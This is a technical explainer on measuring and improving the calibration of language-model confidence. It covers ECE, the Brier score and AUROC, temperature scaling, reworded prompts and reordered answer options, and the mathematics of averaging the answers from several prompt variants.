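# Calibrating language models by rewording prompts and reordering answer options at test time

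## What calibration is and why one prompt gives a misleading confidence

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to its chosen option can be used as its confidence. If the model picks option B and gives it a probability of 90%, its confidence in B is 90%. Calibration is how closely confidence matches correctness. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. But confidence also changes with things that have no bearing on the truth, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options. One response is test-time prompt augmentation, which runs a model on several prompts that ask the same question and combines the outputs, with no retraining.

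If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence each and seven are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, the difference between its average confidence (90%) and its accuracy (70%). Real gaps can be larger. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave with an average confidence of 96%, 93% were right. At a similar confidence, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

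Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. A calibrated model should get about one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong, so one such error doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated.

### Three measures that answer different questions

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

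$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The ten answers above all fall into one bin, so their ECE is 0.2. ECE depends on the choice of bins, which varies between papers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15 bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

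A worse defect of ECE is that a model can push it towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out. If the model had given each of the ten answers a confidence of 0.7, ECE would be exactly zero, but nobody could use those confidences to decide which three answers to check.

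The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and seven are right, the score is 0.25. At 0.7 confidence it falls to 0.21, and it would fall much further if the model gave the seven right answers high confidence and the three wrong ones low confidence. The expected score is lowest only when the model reports the true probabilities. Some studies apply the squared difference to every answer option, not just the chosen one.

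AUROC is the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. It measures only ranking. In the example, it is 0.5, the chance level, whether the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 or 0.7. Halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated model underconfident but leave its AUROC unchanged. A method can therefore improve one of these measures without improving another, so a claim of "better confidence" is unclear unless it names the measure.

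### Reading a probability from the letters

To get a confidence from a multiple-choice prompt, one lists the options under the letters A to D and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. One keeps the four logits that belong to the letters, discards the rest, and rescales the four so that they sum to one:

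$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_j}}$$

With logits of 2, 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.11, 0.83, 0.04 and 0.02, so the answer is B with a confidence of 0.83.

Letters matter here because each is a single token with a single meaning. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found their largest models well calibrated in this format. They did not expect the same without visible options, because a model would have to split its probability between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Rescaling hides how much probability the four letters received in total. Chat models often open with "Certainly" or "Sure", and if most of the probability falls on such words, the letters share a small remainder. It is worth checking that total before trusting the result.

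Temperature scaling is the standard correction for probabilities that are too extreme. It divides every logit by one number $T$ before the rescaling:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. At $T = 2.5$, the confidence in the example drops from 0.83 to 0.51. The practitioner chooses the $T$ that makes the right answers to a set of labelled questions most probable. B remains the most probable option at any $T$, so accuracy cannot change. On one image classifier, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting $T$.

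A temperature fitted on one set of questions does not always suit another. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, fitted a temperature of 1.35 on one group of question sets and found that a second group needed 1.13, so the first value flattened the probabilities too much for the second group. A single temperature applied to all questions also cannot reconcile a model's different answers to two wordings of the same question.

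### What chat training does to the probabilities

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, using example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards. Early studies found that post-training damaged calibration. Kadavath and colleagues saw this in a model trained on human feedback, though a single temperature of 2.5 repaired most of the damage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pre-trained model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and that its calibration was clearly worse after post-training.

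Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the change for six open models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They recorded the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU for each base model and for its chat version, which was prompted in the normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base → chat | Brier, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
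| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.171 → 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.123 → 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.171 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.197 → 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.142 → 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, post-training itself added 0.131 to ECE and the chat format another 0.027. The worst case is close to the limit: a model that is right 58% of the time and almost certain of every answer has an ECE of about 0.42. (That arithmetic fits an ECE computed on the chosen answer, although the paper describes one computed over all four options, so its figures are safer to compare with each other than with those of other studies.)

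The pattern also holds for short written answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The count rose from 50 in the base version of Qwen3-8B to 1,768 in the post-trained version, and the increase across the five pairs ranged from 10-fold to 35-fold. ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell by roughly eight to eleven points in these pairs. That drop explains some of the rise in ECE, but not why errors moved into the near-certain range.

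*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a base model would be calibrated without being trained to be. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Shifting some probability away from its favoured answers on those questions would lower its prediction error, and training to predict text should make such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers, so it doesn't necessarily push the model towards calibration. The kind of post-training seems to matter. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further supervised training on examples of correct answers restored calibration in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reinforcement learning had degraded.

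There is less evidence for the large commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside researchers have mostly measured stated confidence, where the model writes a number, and this can differ considerably from the letter probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models for an answer and a percentage on 200 four-option questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that random guessing at a stated 25% would score, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Overconfidence is therefore common but not universal, and a method that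 only lowers confidence would make some models' calibration worse.

### The same question in other words

Even a model with good average calibration can give an arbitrary confidence on a particular question. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model reads a short story in which Addison practises for a driving exam for months, then must say how one would describe Addison. The model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When the researchers replaced that word with "dedicated", the probability was 0.94. The model is an old one, and the researchers reworded the answer rather than the question. Still, the evidence about Addison was the same in both versions, and running only one would not have shown how much the probability depended on the wording.

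The accuracy of earlier models also varied widely with the prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) moved GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results at the time by changing the prompt's format, its worked examples and their order.

The effect is smaller in recent models, at least for confidence that the model reports on request. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the answers fixed and varied only the prompt that asked DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet models whether each answer was true. Equivalent prompts changed the confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which was enough to move between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. In a system that sends every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer, the wording of the prompt would determine whether those answers were reviewed.

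*Look It Up* (2025) tested two wordings of the confidence request on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet with 100 questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly stable under reworded prompts, though less so in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. These results do not really conflict with the threshold crossings, because correlation does not measure shifts in level. A wording that added 0.1 to every confidence score would give scores that correlate perfectly with the originals but still push many answers over the threshold.

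The order of the options also adds noise to letter probabilities, because many models assign higher probability to certain positions or letters regardless of which option appears there.

### From altered images to reworded prompts

The remedy predates language models. In computer vision, a practitioner can run a trained classifier on several altered copies of a photograph, such as cropped or mirrored versions, and average the predictions. The alterations don't change the object in the picture, so any disagreement among the predictions reflects the classifier's uncertainty. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) places this among the training-free methods, which suit large models because they leave the network unchanged.

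A second line of work trains several networks on the same task and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. These ensembles have worked well with smaller networks, but few people can afford to train five large language models to average them. If one model behaves somewhat differently under each wording of a prompt, then several wordings can be a cheap substitute for several models.

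Jiang and colleagues tried an early form of this with the answer options, adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each one. On their main multiple-choice sets, ECE fell from 0.057 to 0.051 while accuracy stayed at about 77%. On a harder set, ECE fell from 0.144 to 0.122, but temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced it to 0.075. In 2023, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues varied the prompt itself in *Calibrating Language Models via Augmented Prompt Ensembles*, using paraphrased templates and reordered options.

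The procedure has four steps:

1. **Make variants.** Write several prompts that ask the same question, changing only what should not affect the answer.
2. **Run them.** Put each variant to the same model and record the probability of every option, or just the answer if the service hides probabilities.
3. **Combine.** Match the options by their text, because the letters change when the order does, and average. If three variants give the same option 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35, its combined probability is 0.70. If all three give 0.95 to a wrong option, averaging changes nothing.
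4. **Test.** On labelled questions, compare the combined confidence with that of a single prompt, both before and after temperature scaling, and report accuracy separately from ECE, the Brier score and AUROC.

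## Choosing what to change in the prompt

A useful prompt variant keeps the correct answer the same but might change the model's answer. These two aims are in tension. Adding a blank line doesn't alter the correct answer, but it may not affect the model's answer either. If the question is freely rewritten, the model's answer may change only because the question now has a different meaning.

The table lists seven kinds of change. Worked examples are solved questions placed before the real one, and a system message is a developer's standing instruction at the start of the conversation.

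| What changes | Example | Is the right answer certain to stay the same? | Cost of producing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Which city serves as France's capital?" | No. A rewording can turn it into a different question | About one extra model call per question, plus checking |
| Wording of the instruction template | "Answer the question" becomes "Choose the correct option" | Yes, if the task and the labels stay the same | Written once and reused for every question |
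| Worked examples or their order | Three solved questions appear in the order 3, 1, 2 instead of 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Needs questions with known answers, and makes every prompt longer |
| System message | "You are a helpful assistant" becomes "You are a careful examiner" | Yes, unless the new message changes the task | Almost nothing |
| Meaningless tokens | A row of dashes follows the question | Yes, except where symbols carry meaning, as in code | Nothing |
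| Spelling noise | "What is the capital of Frnace?" | No. A typo can fall on a name, a number or a "not" | A short script |
| Order of the options | Paris moves from A to C | Yes, because the options themselves are unchanged, unless one refers to another by its letter | A short script |

Each variant also costs one more run of the model.

Unlike the other changes, swapping the worked examples can change what the model is told about the task. One set may explain the task better than another, which is part of why Zhao and colleagues saw GPT-3's accuracy vary so widely. Averaging over several sets therefore mixes better predictions with worse ones. Rotating the order of the examples within one good set avoids some of this, though order alone can also affect accuracy.

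### Templates and option orders

CAPE (Calibration via Augmented Prompt Ensembles), a 2023 method from Jiang and colleagues, uses paraphrased templates and reordered answer options. No prompt variant depends on another's output, so a practitioner can send them all to the model in one batch. CAPE significantly improved calibration in instruction-tuned models.

The size of CAPE's improvement depends on what its ensemble is compared with. Weng, Li and Martin note in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) that CAPE's baseline was the average performance of its individual prompts. CAPE's own experiments showed that a single prompt with a temperature fitted to the dataset could have a lower ECE than the ensemble without temperature scaling. A practitioner with labelled questions should therefore try temperature scaling on one prompt before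 running ten.

*Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (2024) reproduced the half of CAPE that reorders the answer options. The procedure drew ten orders at random from all possible orders and averaged the model's probabilities across them. This procedure performed about as well as the paper's own calibration method, but it needs the model's token probabilities. Without them, one has to estimate the probabilities for each order by sampling many answers, so ten orders with ten samples each would take 100 calls.

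Weng and colleagues give more detailed figures for templates, although their task was judging whether content was safe, not question answering. They tested seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on every input under 15 templates that kept the task and the two labels fixed. The probability of "unsafe" for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the templates, depending on the model and benchmark. Differences among templates with the same output format accounted for 87% of the variance, so most of it came from the wording.

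Averaging the 15 probabilities gave a lower ECE than the best single template in 10 of 14 pairings of model and benchmark, even though the researchers used the test labels to find that template. On negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors heavily, the average was better in 13 of 14. A practitioner can get most of the improvement with fewer templates. A typical set of three achieved 60% of the full improvement in negative log-likelihood over a median template, five achieved 76% and seven 83%.

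The ranking of the methods changed when labelled data were available. Weng and colleagues used labelled data from one benchmark to choose a single template and fit a correction to it. On new inputs from that benchmark, the corrected template had an average ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.109 for the plain average of 15 templates and 0.049 for the average with a fitted correction. On a second benchmark, without refitting, ECE rose to 0.133 for the corrected single template and 0.097 for the corrected average. So one prompt can be enough when the labelled questions resemble those the system will face, but several are safer when they may not, although the plain average was still poorly calibrated on the second benchmark, with an ECE of 0.163.

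A person can write a handful of templates in a few minutes, but automatic paraphrasing makes sense when one needs many. *State of What Art?* used three automatic methods to paraphrase instructions. *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* also starts from equivalent instructions but learns a weight for each from a small labelled set, so a bad template counts for less.

### Paraphrases, resampling and spelling noise

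Rewording the question itself takes more work, because it has to be done separately for each question. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, tested whether the results justify the extra work. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on six benchmarks with 400 questions each and took a majority vote over several answers to each question. In one condition, the model answered paraphrases of the question. In another, it answered copies with spelling noise, where each word had a 5% chance of a typo or similar corruption. The third condition was plain resampling, which repeats the unchanged question and relies on randomness in the model's reasoning to vary the answers.

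| Method | Accuracy gain over a single call | Questions on which the answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.8 points | 27.4% |
| Spelling noise | 1.2 points | 37.8% |
| Plain resampling | 0.9 points | 22.8% |

Spelling noise produced the most disagreement but not the largest gain. Paraphrases gave about seven more right answers in every 400 questions (95% confidence interval: 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points), and their lead over resampling was statistically significant at the 5% level.

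The study aimed to compare methods at equal numbers of calls, but the accuracy figures do so only roughly. The researchers chose two, four or six runs separately for each method and benchmark, and paraphrasing needs an extra call to write the variants. The disagreement rates use four variants per question for every method, on five of the benchmarks. These rates exclude the film-review benchmark, where the model's answers were nearly always right and almost never changed between runs.

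In this study, Kozodoi and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration. They warn against treating the result of a vote as calibrated confidence, because voting can amplify confident errors. They did not report whether the answers disagree on the questions that the model gets wrong, which is what matters for calibration.

Their figures give one reason to distrust spelling noise. On a set of mathematics problems, answers disagreed on 38.0% of the questions under spelling noise, compared with 8.3% under paraphrasing and 7.4% under resampling. The model gets about 91% of these problems right when it votes over paraphrases, so many of the disagreements must have been on problems it can solve. Confidence based on agreement would therefore be too low for many right answers. A typo in a formula presumably does more harm than one in ordinary prose.

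The gains were also smaller for stronger models. On a multilingual version of MMLU, paraphrasing raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.00 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.25 for Opus 4.5. Spelling noise lowered Opus's accuracy by 1.25 points. These models are no longer the strongest available, and if the trend holds, rewording will do little for the accuracy of current ones. These results don't show whether it would improve their calibration.

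### How far a rewording should go

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, measured calibration with four degrees of rewording. The lightest replaced words with synonyms, the second changed the sentence structure, the third rebuilt the whole question, and the fourth, called expansion, added context and detail. The model answered ten rewordings of each question, and its confidence was the share of those answers that matched the most common one.

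These results are for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. The Brier score here sums the squared differences for all the options, so it can reach 2.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, treated as certain | 74.2% | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| One prompt, letter probabilities | 74.2% | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
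| Synonyms | 61.9% | 0.120 | 0.512 | 0.846 |
| New sentence structure | 55.5% | 0.125 | 0.571 | 0.817 |
| Rebuilt question | 52.5% | 0.102 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| Expansion | 60.2% | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |

ECE alone makes rewording look better than it is. The rebuilt questions have the best ECE in the table, but the model answered them wrong much more often, and they have the worst accuracy and Brier score. No rewording beat the Brier score of the letter probabilities from a single prompt. AUROC did rise, but it is hard to interpret because rewording changes the set of answers being scored. For example, if rewording makes the model miss an easy question, the votes scatter, which makes the new error easy to detect.

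Mistral is one of the worse cases. On the same questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost between five and seven points of accuracy, and it lost almost none on another set of science questions. The comparison between degrees of rewording is also rough, because the researchers generated some versions at a higher sampling temperature, which makes the rewordings more varied.

A simple model explains why stronger rewording lowers confidence. Suppose there are two options, and the model's logit for the first exceeds its logit for the second by $d$. On a single prompt, it gives the first option a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Each rewording shifts the gap by a random amount $\varepsilon$, and the model picks the first option whenever $d + \varepsilon > 0$. If the shifts centre on zero and follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with spread $s$, the share of rewordings that return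 the first option is

$$P(d + \varepsilon > 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/s}}$$

With $d = 2$, the single-prompt probability is 0.88. Rewordings with a spread of $s = 1$ also give a vote share of 0.88, and a spread of 2 lowers it to 0.73. Yang and colleagues proved that the vote share equals the single-prompt probability, which the service may not return, when $s = 1$, and derived an approximation for other spreads.

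The spread $s$ appears in the same place as the temperature $T$ in temperature scaling. In this model, rewording a question more aggressively therefore has the same effect as raising the temperature, and by itself it would not improve the ranking of answers. It could improve the ranking only if the spread were larger on questions that the language model more often gets wrong.

Under this model, shifts that centre on zero would not change the majority answer, given enough rewordings. So when accuracy falls by 14 points, as it did for Mistral under expansion, some rewordings have probably pushed its answers in a consistent direction, as happens when they change the question. Yang and colleagues suspected the same, and found that the Brier score was best at about five rewordings and then got worse.

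A bad rewording does less harm if the answer comes from the original prompt and the variants are used only to estimate confidence in it. Zollo and Zemel (2025) did this with simulated robots in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rewordings of each instruction, such as a request to put a bottle on a rack. The robot acted on the original instruction, so no rewording could make it do the wrong thing. Its confidence was the average over the 20 rewordings. ECE fell in five of six settings, by up to about 40%.

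Rewording the answer options carries similar risks. Jiang and colleagues (2020) machine-translated each option into German and back, then kept the five most frequent results. For "devoted", the paraphrases included "commitment", which cannot describe a person, and the model gave it a probability of only 0.11. The modest gains reported for their main model did not appear in every other test. On questions whose answer is a phrase from a passage, ECE stayed at 0.114 and accuracy fell slightly. With an 11-billion-parameter model, ECE improved from 0.107 to 0.092 on the harder questions but was flat on the easier ones. Using more than ten paraphrases added little.

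### Writing paraphrases and rejecting the bad ones

*Just rephrase it!* includes the science question "What part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food?" The options were teeth in the mouth, saliva in the mouth (the right answer), enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine. One acceptable rewording asked where food undergoes "its initial chemical transformations". The expanded version asked which organ or region "initiates the essential biochemical transformations through enzyme secretion".

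That version should be rejected. Saliva does contain enzymes, so the right answer is still correct on a careful reading, but the added phrase hints at the two options that begin with the word "enzymes". If the model then switches to the stomach, we learn little about how sure it was of its original answer.

A rewording can also lean towards the right answer. Kozodoi and colleagues give an economics question that consists only of the words "Tariffs and quotas", followed by four ways to finish the sentence. One option is about domestic prices and the other three are about the amount sold domestically. Two of the four paraphrases asked about domestic sales or the quantity sold, which all but rules out the option about prices. The model answered these two correctly and got the original and the other two wrong. (The paper counts this as a vote of three to two for the right answer, but the answers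 it lists give three to two for the wrong one.)

In that study, the model saw the options while it wrote the paraphrases, so "domestic sales" could get into the question. Yang and colleagues hid the options from the paraphrasing model. Hiding them is the better default, but it cannot work for a fragment like "Tariffs and quotas", which is incomplete as a question without the options.

The following procedure takes account of these problems:

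1. Set aside questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is true?" For these, vary the template or the option order instead.
2. Give a model the question without its options and ask for four or five rewordings in a single call. Tell it to change vocabulary and sentence structure only, to add no context, and to keep every name, number, unit, negation and formatting instruction. The model that answers the questions can do this itself: Haiku's own paraphrases served it as well as those from Sonnet or Opus, at a third to a fifth of the cost.
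3. Attach the original options with a script, so that the rewording model has no chance to alter them.
4. Remove duplicates, and use the script to flag any rewording that has lost a number or a name or has gained or lost a "not".
5. In a separate call, show a model the original question, the rewording and the options, and ask whether any option could be right for one question and wrong for the other. Ask also whether the rewording adds a hint. Reject it if the answer to either is yes.
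6. Read a few dozen of the survivors by hand. The checking model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote them.
7. On labelled questions, compare the accuracy of the rewordings with that of the original wording. A drop of several points means that bad paraphrases are still getting through.

The check in step 5 must not use the model's answers to the rewordings, because disagreement between sound paraphrases is the evidence of uncertainty. Discarding every paraphrase whose answer differs from the rest would leave variants that always agree, and a confidence close to 100% on every question.

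Paraphrasing does not require sampling more answers. In *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote several paraphrases of each question, and the researchers divided a fixed number of sampled answers equally among them. A practitioner who already samples 20 answers to one wording could instead sample four answers to each of five wordings, and the only extra work would be writing and checking the paraphrases.

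## Combining the answers into one probability

After running $K$ variants of a question, a practitioner has $K$ probabilities for every option and needs one. Let $p_{kj}$ be the probability that the model gives option $j$ under variant $k$. The simplest rule takes the mean, which statisticians call a linear pool:

$$\bar p_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{kj}$$

Another rule averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

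$$g_j = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_{kj}\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_{ki}\right)}$$

Majority voting only counts which option came first under each variant:

$$v_j = \frac{\text{number of variants whose most probable option is } j}{K}$$

Under all three rules, the answer is the option with the highest combined value, and that value is the confidence. In the earlier example, where three variants gave an option 0.95, 0.80 and 0.35, the mean was 0.70. If the question has only two options, the log rule gives 0.78 and the vote share is 0.67.

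Voting discards the most information, because a variant that favours an option at 0.51 counts as much as one that favours it at 0.99. With five variants, the vote share can only be a multiple of 0.2. But voting needs no probabilities, so it still works when a service returns only text. The mean uses the size of each probability but doesn't show how much they disagree. Variants at 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 have the same mean as three variants at 0.70, so the separate probabilities are worth storing.

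The log rule also discards the disagreement among variants, and it gives great weight to probabilities near zero. If nine variants give the right option 0.6 and a tenth gives it one in a million, the vote share is 0.9 and the mean is 0.54, but the tenth variant pulls the log rule's result down to 0.27. That would be reasonable if the model gave such low probabilities only on strong evidence, but post-trained models often give wrong answers probabilities near one. The plain mean is a sensible default. Weng and colleagues compared 13 combination rules on their safety classifiers, and the plain mean had the lowest negative log-likelihood in 12 of 14 pairings of model and benchmark.

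### Why averaging improves the Brier score

Averaging has one guaranteed benefit, which takes only a few lines to prove. Take a single option and let $y$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The error of each variant is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth:

$$p_k - y = (p_k - \bar p) + (\bar p - y)$$

Now square both sides and average over the variants. The cross term vanishes because distances from a mean sum to zero, which leaves

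$$\underbrace{(\bar p - y)^2}_{\text{score of the mean}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - y)^2}_{\text{mean score}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)^2}_{\text{spread}}$$

The spread is never negative, so the mean prediction scores at least as well as the variants do on average.

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 under one prompt and 0.3 under another, the Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.25. The mean prediction is 0.6. Each prediction is 0.3 away from it, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The averaged prediction therefore scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which matches the score calculated directly, (0.6 − 1)².

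If that option had been wrong, the two scores would have been 0.81 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.45, and the averaged probability would have scored 0.36. The gain is 0.09 whether the option is right or wrong. Krüger (2024) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that for a family of scores, including the Brier score summed over several options, the gain doesn't depend on which answer is right. A practitioner can therefore compute the gain over the prompts' mean score without knowing the right answers.

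But the guarantee covers only the average prompt. In the example, the prompt that gave 0.9 scored 0.01, far better than 0.16. And if most of the prompts are bad, their average may be bad too. Weng and colleagues compared their averaged predictions with a constant prediction, the share of unsafe items in the training data. The average had a lower negative log-likelihood than the constant for six of seven models on the benchmark that supplied those data, but for only two on the second benchmark.

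The identity also requires the probability of the same option under every variant, so it does not apply to a Brier score computed only on the chosen answer. For example, suppose C is the right answer to a three-option question. One prompt gives A 0.40, B 0.25 and C 0.35, and another gives A 0.25, B 0.40 and C 0.35. Under each prompt the model chooses a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.40, which scores 0.16. Averaging gives C 0.35 and A and B 0.325 each, so the chosen answer is now right, but its score is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42, which is much worse. Summed over all three options, the score improves slightly, from 0.645 to 0.634, as the identity requires. The summed score is therefore safer to report when variants often lead to different answers.

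The identity also shows how quickly the benefit of adding variants shrinks. If the variants are random draws from a large pool of similar ones, and an option's probability has variance $\sigma^2$ across the pool, then averaging $K$ of them lowers the expected Brier score by $\sigma^2(1 - 1/K)$. Two variants give half of the possible gain, five give 80% and ten give 90%. The improvements that Weng and colleagues measured with three, five and seven templates leveled off similarly. In Zollo and Zemel's robot experiments, calibration error generally fell as they averaged over more instructions, and averaging beat the single instruction with all three prompts they tried for generating the rewordings.

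A similar guarantee holds for negative log-likelihood. The mean probability never does worse than the variants do on average, but the size of the gain depends on which option is right. With the log rule, the gain is again the same whichever option is right, and equals $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the denominator in the formula for $g_j$. In the three-variant example, $Z$ is 0.83 and the gain is 0.19.

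### Why the average can still be miscalibrated

A better Brier score does not imply better calibration. For example, a model might judge a set of true-or-false statements, half of them true, under two prompts. Under each prompt, it gives every statement either a 0.8 or a 0.2 probability of being true and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its errors under one prompt are independent of its errors under the other.

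The two prompts agree on 68% of the statements. Their averaged confidence there is 0.8, but two independent prompts that agree are right 94% of the time. They disagree on the other 32%, where the average is 0.5, which is correct because the model has no better than even odds of being right. Averaging improves the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.131 but raises ECE from zero to 0.096.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities are not extreme enough. The average is underconfident because it doesn't account for agreement between separate pieces of evidence. If two prompts each produce 0.8 for different reasons, the combined probability should be higher than 0.8, but their mean is still 0.8. The log rule has the same limitation.

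Krüger shows how large the underconfidence is. A forecast of $p$ implies an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, and for a calibrated forecast the actual score matches it. Averaging raises the expected score by the spread and lowers the actual score by the same amount, so the gap between them is twice the spread. In the true-or-false example, the average spread is 0.029. The averaged forecast has an expected score of 0.189 and an actual score of 0.131, a gap of 0.058, or twice the spread.

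Wu and Gales (2021) concluded in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that averaging calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident forecast whenever the combined forecast is more accurate than the separate ones are on average. Because the separate forecasts are calibrated, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy. Averaging can't raise that confidence, since the highest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the highest probabilities.

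Whether averaging helps therefore depends on how overconfident the model is to begin with. Most chat models are overconfident in their letter probabilities, so lowering their confidence moves it toward their accuracy. The safety classifiers that Weng and colleagues tested are an extreme case. Under a typical prompt, their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, so averaging could lower it a lot before making them underconfident. Base models are usually better calibrated, so a much smaller reduction would make them underconfident.

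One model's answers to different prompts also share most of their errors, unlike the two in the example. They add less independent evidence, so averaging them should cause less underconfidence and bring a smaller gain than averaging unrelated forecasters' predictions would.

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, described this problem earlier in image classifiers. They trained sets of 30 networks on small samples of images and averaged the predictions in each set. The average was always less confident than the separate networks, which improved calibration when the networks were overconfident but typically worsened it when they were already calibrated or underconfident.

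*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) found that two remedies for overconfidence can overcorrect when used together. The remedies were averaging several networks and mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels so that the network learns to give less extreme probabilities. Each improved calibration alone. Together they raised accuracy but made calibration worse, because the networks were already underconfident and averaging lowered their confidence further. The researchers fixed this by applying mixup only to classes on which confidence exceeded accuracy. Averaging prompts can also overcorrect if something else, such as a temperature fitted to each prompt, has already lowered the confidence.

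### Fitting the temperature after averaging

If a practitioner fits a temperature to each prompt and then averages, the first step makes the prompts calibrated and the second makes the result underconfident. It is better to average first and fit one temperature to the result. An average has no logits of its own, but its logarithms serve the same purpose, so the scaled probability is

$$q_j = \frac{\bar p_j^{\,1/T}}{\sum_i \bar p_i^{\,1/T}}$$

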